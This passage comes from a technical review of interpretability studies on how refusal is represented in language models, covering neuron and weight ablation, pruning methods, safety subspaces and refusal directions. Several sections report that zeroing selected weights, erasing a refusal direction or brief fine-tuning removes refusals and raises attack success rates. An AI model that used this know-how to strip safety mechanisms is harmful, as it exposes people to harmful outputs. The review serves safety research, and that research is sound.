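|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
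| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts and 2.4% of the legal ones. Ablating the LRP rows clearly increased refusals for both types of prompt, and the way those rows were spread across layers cannot explain the increase.

However, the comparison exaggerates the size of the effect. The last term of the formula makes LRP less likely to select rows that matter for ordinary text, but the random selections could include those rows. On the hate prompts, ablating the random rows reduced refusals from 48.8% to 27.4%, so part of the gap comes from damage caused by the control. A better control would draw random rows that are as unimportant for ordinary text as the ones LRP selects.

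The medical and legal results come from badly damaged models. Zeroing 10% of the rows raised perplexity to between 40 and 52 and reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems to zero. The edits for hate and crime were milder, but they still lowered mathematics accuracy by 22 to 34 percentage points from a baseline of 51%.

The edits also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, the refusal rate rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%, although the model refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts for hate and crime. Removing these rows may therefore have made the model more likely to refuse prompts with alarming language, rather than better at recognising harm.

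Zeroing the rows with the largest mean activations had the opposite effect to zeroing those selected by LRP, reducing refusals of hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4%. Eswar and colleagues suggest that these rows include some that refusal depends on. But this method doesn't subtract the activations for harmless requests, so the result shows little about contrasts in activations or about correlation networks.

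### Different rows with the same effect

LRP and integrated gradients both installed refusals, but they mostly chose different rows. Across the four models, 6% to 11% of the top 1% of rows under one method were also in the top 1% under the other. Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their rows. The Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared rows divided by the number in either set, was 3% to 6%.

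Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce it. In Llama-3.1-8B, at least, the two methods may instead have found different stages of one process. There, 40% of the rows found by integrated gradients were in the first third of the layers, while 44% of those found by LRP were in the last third. If the late rows depend on the early ones, disrupting either stage would have the same result, even though neither set could replace the other. This explanation fits Qwen3-8B less well, because the rows found by both methods were concentrated in early layers and the overlap was just as low. Zeroing one set and then measuring the added effect of zeroing the other would help distinguish the two explanations.

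Because the overlap is low, Eswar and colleagues claim sufficiency and specificity but not necessity. The rows are sufficient in that zeroing them installs refusals, and specific in that zeroing random rows in the same layers does not. If several largely separate sets of rows can each produce the effect, the model does not need any particular set. Eswar and colleagues say that sufficiency and specificity are enough for editing a model, but that claiming to have found the mechanism would require evidence of necessity.

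Eswar and colleagues removed rows that favour helpful answers and observed new refusals. To test whether particular rows are necessary for refusal, they would have had to remove the rows behind the model's existing refusals. Their sufficiency test also did not keep the chosen rows while removing comparable components, so it does not show that those rows can produce refusals by themselves.

Even a single method, LRP, selected different rows for different harms. In Qwen3-8B, its rows for hate and crime had an overlap of 0.445, and its rows for medical and legal requests had an overlap of 0.287, but overlap across the two pairs was at most 0.13. A search that combined all harmful prompts would hide this division.

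The studies also disagree about which part of the transformer matters most. Zhao and colleagues found 77% of safety neurons in attention in the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated in the MLP, because 77.6% of the rows LRP ranks highest in Llama-3.1-8B feed MLP neurons. But two-thirds of the model's rows feed MLP neurons, so the concentration is slight.

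### Testing candidates one at a time

A score only identifies candidate neurons, and the next step is to test how many of them have an effect. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for ten vision-language models, which take images as well as text, in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* An MLP neuron's activation in these models is the product of two numbers, and they count each number as a separate neuron. They also include the outputs of attention.

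For the search on text, they used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests, keeping the harmful ones that a model refused and the harmless ones that it answered. This selection leaves harm and refusal confounded. They measured how far each neuron's average activation differed between the two groups, in units of its standard deviation. With groups of equal size, a difference of d corresponds to a correlation of

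r = d / √(d² + 4)

between the neuron's activation and the refusal label, so d = 2 gives r = 0.71. Ranking neurons by d is therefore much like correlating each of them with the trait column of a correlation network. The search kept 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model out of about a million neurons.

They then tested the 500 strongest candidates in each model. For each one, they replaced its activation with its average on harmless requests and measured how much the probability of a refusal opening fell over 250 harmful requests. They did the same with 300 control neurons from outside the candidate pool, with a similar spread over layers, and calculated

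Z = (candidate's average drop − controls' average drop) / standard deviation of controls' drops

A candidate passed if its drop was significantly larger than the controls' drops, after correcting for the number of tests. Only 34 to 76 of the 500 candidates (7% to 15%) passed. The rest had no detectable effect of their own, though they were among the neurons that best tracked refusal. The weaker candidates that Li and colleagues didn't test would probably have passed less often.

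Some neurons may also have passed the test too easily because, as with the safety pathways, replacing a candidate neuron's activation probably disturbs the model more than replacing a control neuron's.

### The search for backups

A neuron that failed the test could still be a backup that matters only when another neuron stops working. Li and colleagues therefore fixed the confirmed neurons at their average values on harmless inputs and repeated the search twice. Over the three rounds, they confirmed 76, 22 and 7 neurons in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and 50, 55 and 25 in a version of Qwen3.5-9B that reasons before answering. The totals ranged from 48 to 130 neurons per model.

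Some of the later neurons may not be backups. Each round removes the confirmed neurons from the pool and ranks the rest again, so the next 500 can include untested neurons. A neuron might also narrowly fail in one round and narrowly pass in the next. To identify a backup, an experimenter has to show that the neuron's effect grows once the others are ablated.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures an attention head's effect before and after removing the main heads, in tasks unrelated to safety. It then checks whether the heads whose effect grows are also the ones that repair the behaviour. The two measures agreed in direction in 11 of 12 test cases.

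A small effect after ablation can have other causes too. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes what happens when experimenters remove the heads that copy a name from earlier in a text. A backup head partly replaces them, but heads that normally suppress the name also weaken, which offsets some of the loss without any spare component. Similarly, a model could keep refusing after an ablation because the components that promote a helpful answer had weakened too.

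Removing all the confirmed neurons reduced refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points on held-out requests from the same collections, and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection. In the seven models that Li and colleagues tested for general knowledge, accuracy changed by no more than 0.3 points. On direct harmful requests, refusals fell from 93% to 6% in the small model Qwen3-VL-2B, but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B. Even after three rounds, the 100 neurons confirmed in Qwen3.5-9B were unnecessary for most of its refusals.

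### Refusing in other words

Li and colleagues measured success by the probability of words that begin a refusal, so their search could also find neurons that only affect how refusals are worded. They checked for this by scoring the ablated models with both a keyword search and a language model as judge. If an ablation removes stock phrases but the model still declines, the refusal rate falls under the keyword search but not under the judge.

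On one set of new requests, ablation reduced Gemma-4-31B's refusals by 23.5 points according to keyword matching but only 2.0 according to the judge. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the reductions were 22.5 and 21.0 points. On these requests, the ablated neurons mostly affected phrasing in Gemma, while in the small Qwen model they affected whether it refused. On a second set of requests, the two measures nearly agreed for Gemma, so what the neurons affect can depend on the prompts as well as the model.

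Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, report a clearer case of neurons that control only phrasing. Ablating about 50 MLP neurons, 0.014% of the total, changed the format of 80% of a model's responses to 520 harmful prompts. Only three of the responses complied with the request, all with disclaimers. Scoring the responses by keyword might have made these neurons look necessary for refusal.

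Ablating the 50 neurons in Qwen models reduced the difference in score between refusal openings and compliant openings by 61%, but a model still favours refusal as long as this difference stays above zero. The same kind of ablation in Gemma had no effect on the difference. A group of neurons can therefore be important for the refusal score in one family of models without determining whether the model refuses, and have no counterpart in another family.

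### Safety neurons across languages

Several teams have looked for safety neurons that different languages share. Zhang and colleagues ranked rows and columns of the attention matrices by how much removing each one changed the model's output. They selected neurons for each language using Miao and colleagues' rule, which discards those that also score highly on ordinary requests. They call a neuron shared if it also appears in the English set.

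Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, studied the outputs of MLP matrices instead. They took the 5,000 highest-scoring outputs in each of six languages and defined the shared set as those in all six lists. Both teams masked the neurons they found and compared the effect with that of masking the same number of random neurons. The table shows the change in attack success rate on MultiJail, in percentage points.

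| Study | Model | Random neurons | Each language's own safety neurons | Shared neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +2.7 | +32.6 | +11.9 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8 | +36.0 | +5.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | +0.5 | +60.4 | +52.7 |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | −1.1 | +49.9 | +45.1 |

The random groups in the table are the same size as the larger sets. Random groups the size of the shared sets changed the rate by less than 2.5 points in both studies.

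In both studies, ablating the chosen neurons has a far larger effect than ablating random ones. The shared neurons account for about 90% of that effect in Xie and colleagues' study, but roughly 15% to 35% in Zhang and colleagues'. Zhang and colleagues' averages for the shared and full sets cover slightly different languages, but their figures still contradict their claim that the two sets have comparable effects.

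Xie and colleagues scored each output by a contrast in activation, with no gradient:

score = z(Δ/ρ) + z(Δ)

Δ is how much higher the average activation is on harmful requests than on harmless ones, ρ is the standard deviation within each group, and z standardises the values within a matrix. A score based on activations can identify neurons with large effects if it compares harmful and harmless requests. The mean-activation score in the audit did not make this comparison.

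The second term favours neurons whose activations change by a large amount, which again makes the random control weaker than it looks. The neurons in all six lists also likely have the highest scores overall. Masking the same number of top-scoring neurons from a single language would show whether being shared matters in itself.

Zhao and colleagues found similar overlaps but drew the opposite conclusion, that safety neurons are specific to each language. In their study, two languages usually shared less than 30% of their safety neurons. In the study by Xie and colleagues, the neurons shared by all the languages make up 21% of each language's set in Qwen3-8B and 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. Both studies found much more sharing than chance would produce, since two random sets of about 0.5% of a model's neurons would share about 0.5% of their members. But in both, most of a language's safety neurons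 were not common to all the languages.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* provides evidence that safety neurons have little to do with general ability. Masking them did much more damage to safety than masking random neurons, but both had similar, limited effects on general multilingual and visual tasks.

### What a graph would have to add

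If each neuron contributed separately to refusal, a ranking would be enough. Liu and colleagues tested this in *Perturbation Probing* with 105 pairs of neurons in four models. They compared the effect of ablating both neurons with the sum of their separate effects:

error = |E₁₂ − E₁ − E₂| / |E₁₂|

For neurons with measurable effects in Qwen3-4B, adding their separate effects predicted their combined effect with an average error of 0.022. If ablating two neurons separately lowered the refusal score by 0.3 and 0.2, ablating both would lower it by about 0.5. A graph therefore adds little information about such neurons. But the researchers acknowledge that the test is uninformative about neurons whose separate effects are too small to measure, which include redundant neurons.

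Repeated rounds of ablation can still miss redundant neurons. If two neurons can each sustain refusal alone, ablating either one leaves refusal intact, so neither passes the first round. Later rounds hold fixed only the neurons that have already passed, so repeating the search does not reveal the pair. A correlation graph might link the two.

The neurons that Li and colleagues rejected would make a good test of whether correlations contain information that the ranking lacks. Depending on the model, 424 to 466 of the 500 candidates failed the first round. An experimenter could group these by correlation and ablate one group at a time, then do the same with random groups of rejected candidates matched for size, spread over layers and individual scores. If ablating the correlated groups reduced refusals more, the correlations would contain additional information.

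A graph might also help with behaviour that no single neuron affects much. When Li and colleagues repeated their search with harmful images and a neutral written request, they confirmed between 0 and 9 neurons per model, and removing them had no consistent effect on new images. Yet nine of the ten models refused more than half of such requests. Removing the neurons found with text reduced these refusals by an average of 20 points. The remaining refusals may involve many neurons with small effects, and correlations might show which of them to ablate together.

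A correlation graph could also divide a ranked list of neurons into parts that do different things. The list mixes neurons that detect harm, neurons that lead the model to decline, and neurons that choose the words of the apology. If the graph separated them, ablating the apology neurons should change the keyword rate but not the judge's rate, while ablating the neurons that lead the model to decline should change both. Ablating the harm-detecting neurons should change the model's answer when asked whether a request is harmful. Random divisions of the same list would serve as the control.

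A graph could also help explain why LRP and integrated gradients select such different rows. If rows from both methods fell into the same modules more often than by chance, the modules would be a more repeatable unit than either list. The experimenter would still have to ablate the modules, because mean activation also gave highly repeatable results in the audit but failed when Eswar and colleagues removed the rows it selected.

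## Whether safety sits in a fixed set of weights

If a model had a single safety module, engineers should find it in the same place whichever harmful prompts they used. They could then protect it during fine-tuning. Weights are a natural place to look, because they are the same for every prompt.

### A sparse region in Llama 2

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched the chat versions of Llama 2 for weights that matter for safety but not for general ability. They scored single weights, which they call "neurons", with a method named SNIP:

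score = average of |w × g|

Here w is the weight and g is the gradient of the model's loss on a given response, so the score is like activation times gradient, but for weights. They calculated one set of scores from refusals of harmful requests and another from helpful answers to ordinary requests. In each row of a matrix, they took the weights with the highest scores for refusals and discarded any that also scored highly for ordinary answers.

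The second step, sparing the weights needed for ordinary answers, was essential. Without it, zeroing the weights with the highest safety scores eliminated refusals but lowered average accuracy on six tests of language and reasoning from 58% to about 35%. With it, zeroing less than 3% of the weights in the 7B model raised the attack success rate to nearly 100% and left accuracy above 50%. Refusals were counted by searching for set phrases, and the accuracy tests only require choosing between given answers, so some of the "successful" attacks may have produced poor text.

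They got a similar result by dividing each matrix into ranks, pieces that each write to a single direction in the matrix's output, and removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 ranks (about 2.5%). In one case, they removed six safety ranks while protecting the 96 ranks most important for ordinary answers. The attack success rate rose to 71% in normal use and to above 90% under two kinds of attack, while accuracy was still 58%.

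However, freezing the region did not preserve refusal. Fine-tuning the model on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to 94%. When Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores, up to 67% of all weights, the same fine-tuning still raised it to 89%. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism. The remaining weights can change the inputs to the frozen ones or outweigh their outputs. A region can therefore be necessary for refusal in the original model but not enough to preserve it after fine-tuning.

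### Ten datasets, ten regions

Wei and colleagues did not check whether a different collection of harmful requests would lead to the same weights. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this for four published methods. (They are not the team that looked for safety neurons in vision-language models.) For each method they used the original dataset and nine new ones of the same size, then measured the overlap of the ten resulting regions by intersection over union (IoU):

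IoU = components in all ten regions / components in at least one region

The table gives the range across models and thresholds for three of the methods. The first method has separate rows for its two scores, SNIP and Wanda. SafeNeuron is the method of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues. NLSR works on LoRA matrices.

| Method | Unit | IoU | IoU after removing components needed for ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
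| SNIP | Single weight | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weight | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Row or column | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR | LoRA weight | 0.01 to 0.45 | 0.001 to 0.09 |

Li and colleagues compare these figures with the ideal of 1 and conclude that the methods do not find a stable region. Compared with chance, the figures look much better. If two random sets each contain a share q of the weights, their expected intersection is q² and their expected union is 2q − q², so

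IoU ≈ q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

For two random sets that each contain 3% of the weights, the intersection divided by the union is about 0.0009/0.0591, or 1.5%. For ten such sets, the chance that a given weight is in all of them is 0.03¹⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a model with 7 billion weights would almost certainly have no weight common to all ten.

With the top 3% of weights by SNIP score, the IoU for Llama 2 7B was 0.33, meaning that about a third of the weights found in any region were found in all of them. This common core must make up between 36% and 83% of each region, because each weight outside it can appear in anywhere from one to nine regions. The core is substantial, but it may have little to do with safety. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so some overlap is expected whatever the data. A fairer baseline would be the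 overlap between regions found with harmful requests and regions found with harmless ones.

The last column of the table gives some evidence on this. For SNIP on Llama 2 7B, removing the top 2% of weights for ordinary answers from the top 1% for refusals lowered the IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. Removing weights lowers the IoU only if they make up a larger share of the common core than of the combined regions, so the weights that recurred most reliably were disproportionately ones that the model also uses for ordinary answers.

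NLSR's lowest score, 0.01 in a Mistral model, could have a different cause. LoRA stores a change to a matrix as the product of two smaller matrices, and many pairs of matrices have the same product. The largest entries of the smaller matrices could therefore be in different positions even if two training runs changed the model in much the same way.

### How different the datasets were

Nine of the ten datasets for each method were samples from a single source, so the ten are not independent tests. Li and colleagues examined this with SafeNeuron on Llama 3 8B by adding datasets one at a time and recalculating the IoU, after removing the components needed for ordinary answers. The IoU fell by 3.3% when the last dataset added was one of the nine similar ones, and by 23.7% when it was the original dataset, which came from elsewhere. Testing only samples from one source would therefore have made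 the region seem settled.

They also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, such as drugs or human trafficking. For SNIP and Wanda, datasets with more similar meanings gave more similar regions, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77, though these come from only five datasets, or ten pairs. For SafeNeuron, with twelve datasets, the correlations were much weaker (0.12 to 0.28). Part of what SNIP and Wanda find may therefore be specific to the subject of the request.

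The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of neighbouring layers. Its first stage compares the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests. On all ten datasets, these states were nearly indistinguishable in the early layers, diverged in the middle layers, and then stayed apart. The second stage tries to find the run's exact boundaries by scaling the weights in a run of layers and counting refusals of harmless requests. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the original counts, and new datasets gave different boundaries. In Llama 2, refusals peaked when the run ended at several different layers between 16 and 29. The approximate depth at which harmful and harmless requests separate was much more repeatable than the boundaries of any region.

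Li and colleagues measured only which components the methods selected, not the effect of removing those components. They raise the possibility that two regions with little overlap might still have the same effect on refusals if the model is redundant.

### Directions instead of single weights

Safety might also depend on a pattern spread over many weights, which a list of the highest-scoring weights could miss. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such patterns in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version to get the change made by alignment training, which teaches a model to be helpful as well as to refuse. They then used singular value decomposition to find the main directions of this change in each weight matrix, which together define a subspace.

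If these directions were specific to safety, they should matter more for training that damages safety than for unrelated training. The researchers fine-tuned the chat models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers. They then compared keeping only the part of the resulting weight changes along the main alignment directions with keeping only the part along random directions. With half the directions kept, the alignment directions and the random ones each preserved about half of the change, measured by its squared size.

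The table converts their scores into the share of each effect that remained. If fine-tuning raises mathematics accuracy from 0.47 to 0.61 and the partial change raises it to 0.55, the share is 0.08/0.14, or 57%.

| Model | Mathematics, alignment directions | Mathematics, random directions | Harmfulness, alignment directions | Harmfulness, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52% | 39% | 56% | 43% |
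| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 57% | 43% | 69% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36% | 27% | 49% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 14% | 44% | 22% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 50% | 52% | 25% |

In every model, the alignment directions preserved more of both effects than random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a large effect in these directions. The table supports this, but in four of the five models the advantage over random directions was larger for harmfulness than for mathematics. The percentages are rough, because the original scores have only two decimal places and the two effects use different scales. Even so, they are consistent with some specialisation within directions that mostly serve general learning.

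The researchers then compared the changes directly. Suppose that one change has k₁ main directions and another has k₂, in a space of d dimensions. Their measure adds up the squared cosines of the angles between every direction in one set and every direction in the other:

overlap = Σ cos²θ / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 1 if the smaller subspace lies inside the larger one and 0 if the two are at right angles. Random subspaces have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, so two random 100-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would have an overlap of about 0.02.

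Alignment training makes a model refuse more, and harmful fine-tuning makes it refuse less. If safety had its own subspace, both should change the weights along it in opposite directions, which the measure would count as overlap. But the largest overlap was between harmful and mathematical fine-tuning. This could be partly because both started from the chat model and used the same training procedure. That does not explain why training base models only on safe responses produced a change that overlapped more with mathematical fine-tuning than with harmful fine-tuning.

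This is good evidence against a large subspace that only safety uses. It is weaker evidence against a small one, because the measure weights every direction equally, so a single safety direction among 100 shared ones would hardly affect the score. Their test on activations, which found that harmful and mathematical prompts occupy overlapping subspaces, has the same limitation, because two groups of points can occupy the same subspace and still lie on opposite sides of a line through it. Wei and colleagues fitted linear classifiers to the activations of individual attention heads in Llama 2, and for more than half the heads, the classifier separated harmful from harmless requests with over 95% accuracy.

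### Neurons that recur

Behrouzi and colleagues, who select MLP neurons with a classifier of this kind, found much more stability. They keep a neuron if its classifier weight is positive and more than three standard deviations above the average for its layer. Across ten text models, the neuron sets had an average Jaccard overlap (IoU) of 76.8% between random seeds and 90.2% between two collections of harmful prompts. If the classifier's weights are normally distributed, about 0.13% of neurons pass, and the overlap expected by chance is under 0.1%.

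These figures are not directly comparable with those of Li and colleagues, because IoU tends to fall as the number of sets rises. Two sets of equal size with an overlap of 90.2% share about 95% of their members. If ten sets shared the same 95% and the remaining 5% of each set were unique to it, their IoU would be 0.65. Before the removal of components needed for ordinary answers, Wanda's IoU of 0.55 to 0.72 and SafeNeuron's of 0.48 to 0.62 are not far from 0.65.

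Cutoffs also exaggerate small differences. If the scores of all weights on two datasets had bell-shaped distributions and a correlation of 0.95, the two lists of the top 3% would share only about 70% of their members, for an IoU of about 0.55, because a tiny change in score can move a weight near the cutoff in or out. Behrouzi and colleagues attribute most of the variation between seeds to such borderline neurons. They also found that a looser cutoff of two standard deviations gave slightly better results when they trained the selected neurons, so the boundary of the set seems to be chosen for convenience.

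The choice of unit can also affect how much overlap a search finds. If two datasets each depend on a different half of the weights feeding one neuron, a search over neurons finds that neuron for both datasets, while a search over weights finds no overlap. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because SafeNeuron uses whole rows and columns and was no more stable than Wanda, which uses single weights.

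The most important difference may be what each method compares. Behrouzi and colleagues look for neurons that distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and they used the same harmless prompts, which were reasoning questions, with both harmful collections. A neuron that distinguishes reasoning questions from short commands would be selected both times, just as a gene module can reappear in new samples because they were prepared with the same flaw. A harder test would change the harmless prompts as well.

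The classifier measures harm recognition, while SNIP and Wanda measure importance for refusal. Harm recognition could involve a stable set of neurons while the weights that produce refusals vary with the data. The stability tests cannot settle this because they did not include ablation. In the audit by Eswar and colleagues, the mean-activation ranking was also highly stable, but it poorly predicted which rows a model could function without.

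### Testing the effect on other kinds of harm

A region found with one dataset can instead be judged by its effect on another. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, for weights that help a model write harmful answers rather than weights that help it refuse. They used a version of SNIP that keeps the sign of the score to separate weights that promote a harmful answer from weights that suppress it. They spared weights important for ordinary tasks, then zeroed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights out of 8 billion.

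Zeroing the selected weights sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the researchers had disabled refusal and supplied the opening words of a harmful reply. Zeroing random weights of similar size in the same matrices had almost no effect. The researchers also selected weights using one kind of harm, such as malware, and tested the model on another, such as hate speech, after removing prompts that belonged to both. Harmful answers still fell substantially for almost every pair.

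The selected weights overlapped much more between two kinds of harm than between a kind of harm and a set of trivia questions. Trivia is a weak control because its answers are a few words long, while many harmful answers are lists of instructions. Harmless instructions would be a better control for testing whether the shared weights are specific to harm. The pruned models also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often, so pruning did not affect only harmful requests.

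Orgad and colleagues claim that these weights are necessary but not sufficient, since a model that keeps only them stops working. Removing the next-highest-scoring weights also reduced harmful answers, though by less, so the region has no sharp boundary. The region is not a permanent feature of the model either, since fine-tuning on 30 harmful examples largely restored the harmful answers.

Alignment training also seems to affect how separable the weights are. In OLMo 3 7B with refusal disabled, removing the selected weights reduced harmfulness by 38.5% at the checkpoint trained on example answers, and by 94.1% at a later checkpoint trained further on preferences between answers. The limit on lost accuracy was the same for both.

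The same method selected largely different weights for writing harmful answers, refusing, explaining why a request is harmful and recognising harm. A graph that groups all four under "safety" could therefore combine several mechanisms. The results also show that a small set of weights can affect behaviour across many kinds of harm, which the overlap figures alone could not establish.

### Gradients that reflect general learning

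The work on subspaces suggests that a co-gradient graph over weights could fail to separate safety from general language ability. Writing a refusal requires grammar, vocabulary and an understanding of the request, so the gradient of the loss on a refusal reflects all of these as well as anything specific to safety.

Let L be a general learning signal that varies from prompt to prompt, and let S be an independent safety signal with the same variance. Suppose two weights have these gradients:

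g₁ = 3L + S

g₂ = 3L

Only the first weight is related to safety, but the correlation between the two gradients is 9/√(10 × 9), or 0.95. Two weights that both have the gradient 3L + S would have a correlation of 1. The graph would link all of these weights strongly, and a module-finding algorithm could put them in one group. Ablating that group might well destroy refusal, but it would also damage ordinary answers, as happened when Wei and colleagues removed all of the highest-scoring weights.

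One remedy is to pair each harmful request with a harmless one of similar length and form, and subtract the harmless request's gradient from the harmful one's. If L is the same for both requests, this leaves only the part of the gradient that depends on harm. Another remedy is to replace the loss on the whole refusal with the difference in score between a refusal opening and a helpful opening, which cancels much of what the two openings have in common. An analyst should also build the same graph from harmless requests alone, because links that are equally strong there are evidence of general learning, not safety.

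Behrouzi and colleagues found similar gradients within their groups of neurons, but the training data included helpful answers as well as refusals, so the result needs a control. Repeating the measurement while the model trains on mathematics would show whether the similarity has anything to do with safety. If the same neurons had equally similar gradients during that training, a co-gradient graph would probably group them together whatever the model was learning.

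## What circuits and sparse features show about refusal

Thousands of neurons could each contribute a little to one pattern that controls refusal. If so, no short list of neurons or weights would reveal the mechanism. Researchers have looked for such patterns as directions in the residual stream. They have also traced circuits, which are sets of components joined by causal links, and replaced neurons with learned features. Their findings can be used to check a correlation graph.

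### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights. They averaged the residual stream over harmful prompts, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference:

r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

To erase this direction from a stream vector h, the experimenter subtracts the part of h that lies along r:

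h′ = h − [(h · r)/(r · r)] r

If r is (2, 0) and h is (3, 4), erasing the direction of r from h leaves (0, 4). Erasing the direction makes the models refuse fewer harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

Later work found more than one direction with this effect. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions to control refusal instead of calculating them from averages. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions that control refusal both individually and in any positive combination.

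Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, calculated separate directions for 11 kinds of prompt, including hate speech, requests with missing information, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine near 0, so these directions are much more similar than chance would produce. Some of the similarity comes from the method, because most of the directions were calculated using the same average over harmless prompts.

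Adding any of the 11 directions increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. The effects of erasing a direction varied more. Without the safety direction, refusals of harmful requests collapsed, but the model still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond its abilities. Safety refusals therefore seem to share only part of their mechanism with other refusals.

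### Why a direction may not form a module

The stream's component along the refusal direction is a sum of contributions from many parts of the model:

h · r̂ = Σ nᵢ(wᵢ · r̂) + contributions from attention and the initial token vector

Here r̂ is r scaled to length 1, nᵢ is a neuron's activation and wᵢ is its output vector. The sum can be large even if every term is small and the neurons are almost uncorrelated.

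Suppose 1,000 neurons contribute equally to the direction. Each is 0.2 standard deviations more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, and they otherwise vary independently. If half the prompts are harmful, any two of these neurons have a correlation of 0.01, which WGCNA with β = 6 converts to a link strength of about 10⁻¹². Yet the sum of their activations has a correlation of 0.95 with harmfulness. A correlation graph would show no module, although the neurons together distinguish harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

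Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, measured how widely refusal is spread across whole attention and MLP blocks in four real models. They erased the refusal direction from the output of selected blocks and compared the result with erasing it from the residual stream itself. Selecting 28% to 48% of the blocks before the chosen layer was enough to reproduce 88% to 101% of the residual-stream effect.

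A set that includes a third of the blocks can involve tens of thousands of neurons, though they call this sparse. The remaining blocks also mattered in some models. Erasing the direction from them alone gave an attack success rate of 1.6% in Gemma 2 2B and 3.3% in Phi-4 Mini, but 17.8% in Mistral Small 3.2 and 34.6% in Qwen3-4B.

Attention supplied most of the signal that separated harmful from harmless prompts. The MLP contributions were more spread out, and some pushed against refusal. A correlation network of only MLP neurons would therefore omit much of what produces the direction.

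Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the stream's dimensions are enough for steering. The dimensions they kept, 51% to 54% of the total, hold 95% of the direction's squared length. This is weak evidence of concentration, because a direction with random, normally distributed entries would need about 55% of its dimensions to reach the same share. As a control, they randomly rotated the refusal direction and found that it no longer worked with the same masking procedure. But the rotated direction would probably fail to control refusal even with every dimension included, because it is a different direction.

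### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

All these directions come from comparisons that can mix harm recognition with refusal. Zhao and colleagues separated the two by sorting prompts into the four combinations of harm and refusal and comparing the model's internal states at two tokens. At the last token of the request, harmful requests that the model answered had internal states similar to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole input, after the markers that end the user's turn, their states were similar to those of other requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused resembled other harmless requests at the first position and other refused requests at the second.

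In Llama 2, the harm direction and the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. Adding either one to a harmless request could cause a refusal, so Zhao and colleagues distinguished them by asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm, which it had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

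The first result is good evidence that the harm direction affects the model's judgment. The second is less convincing, because "No" can also be a refusal. Adding the refusal direction to a harmful request also produced "No", although the correct answer was "Certainly". The direction may just make negative words more likely. In an online discussion, Zhao and colleagues accept that it may produce refusal words without a deeper decision to refuse.

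Harm recognition was also harder to remove, since fine-tuning a model to accept harmful requests left its internal harm signal largely unchanged. A detector based on this signal in a Qwen2 model was 75% accurate on requests that use persuasion to get around refusals. Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe text, was 17.8% accurate on the same requests.

*HARC* (2026) also describes harm and refusal as separable, and presents a training method that ties their directions together. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports similar results for a multilingual model. At layer 11, the harm directions for English and several Indian languages were closely aligned, with cosines of about 0.90 to 0.95. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, and its size grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18. Some of that growth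 may be unrelated to refusal, since the residual stream tends to grow as layers add to it.

### A gap of 13 layers

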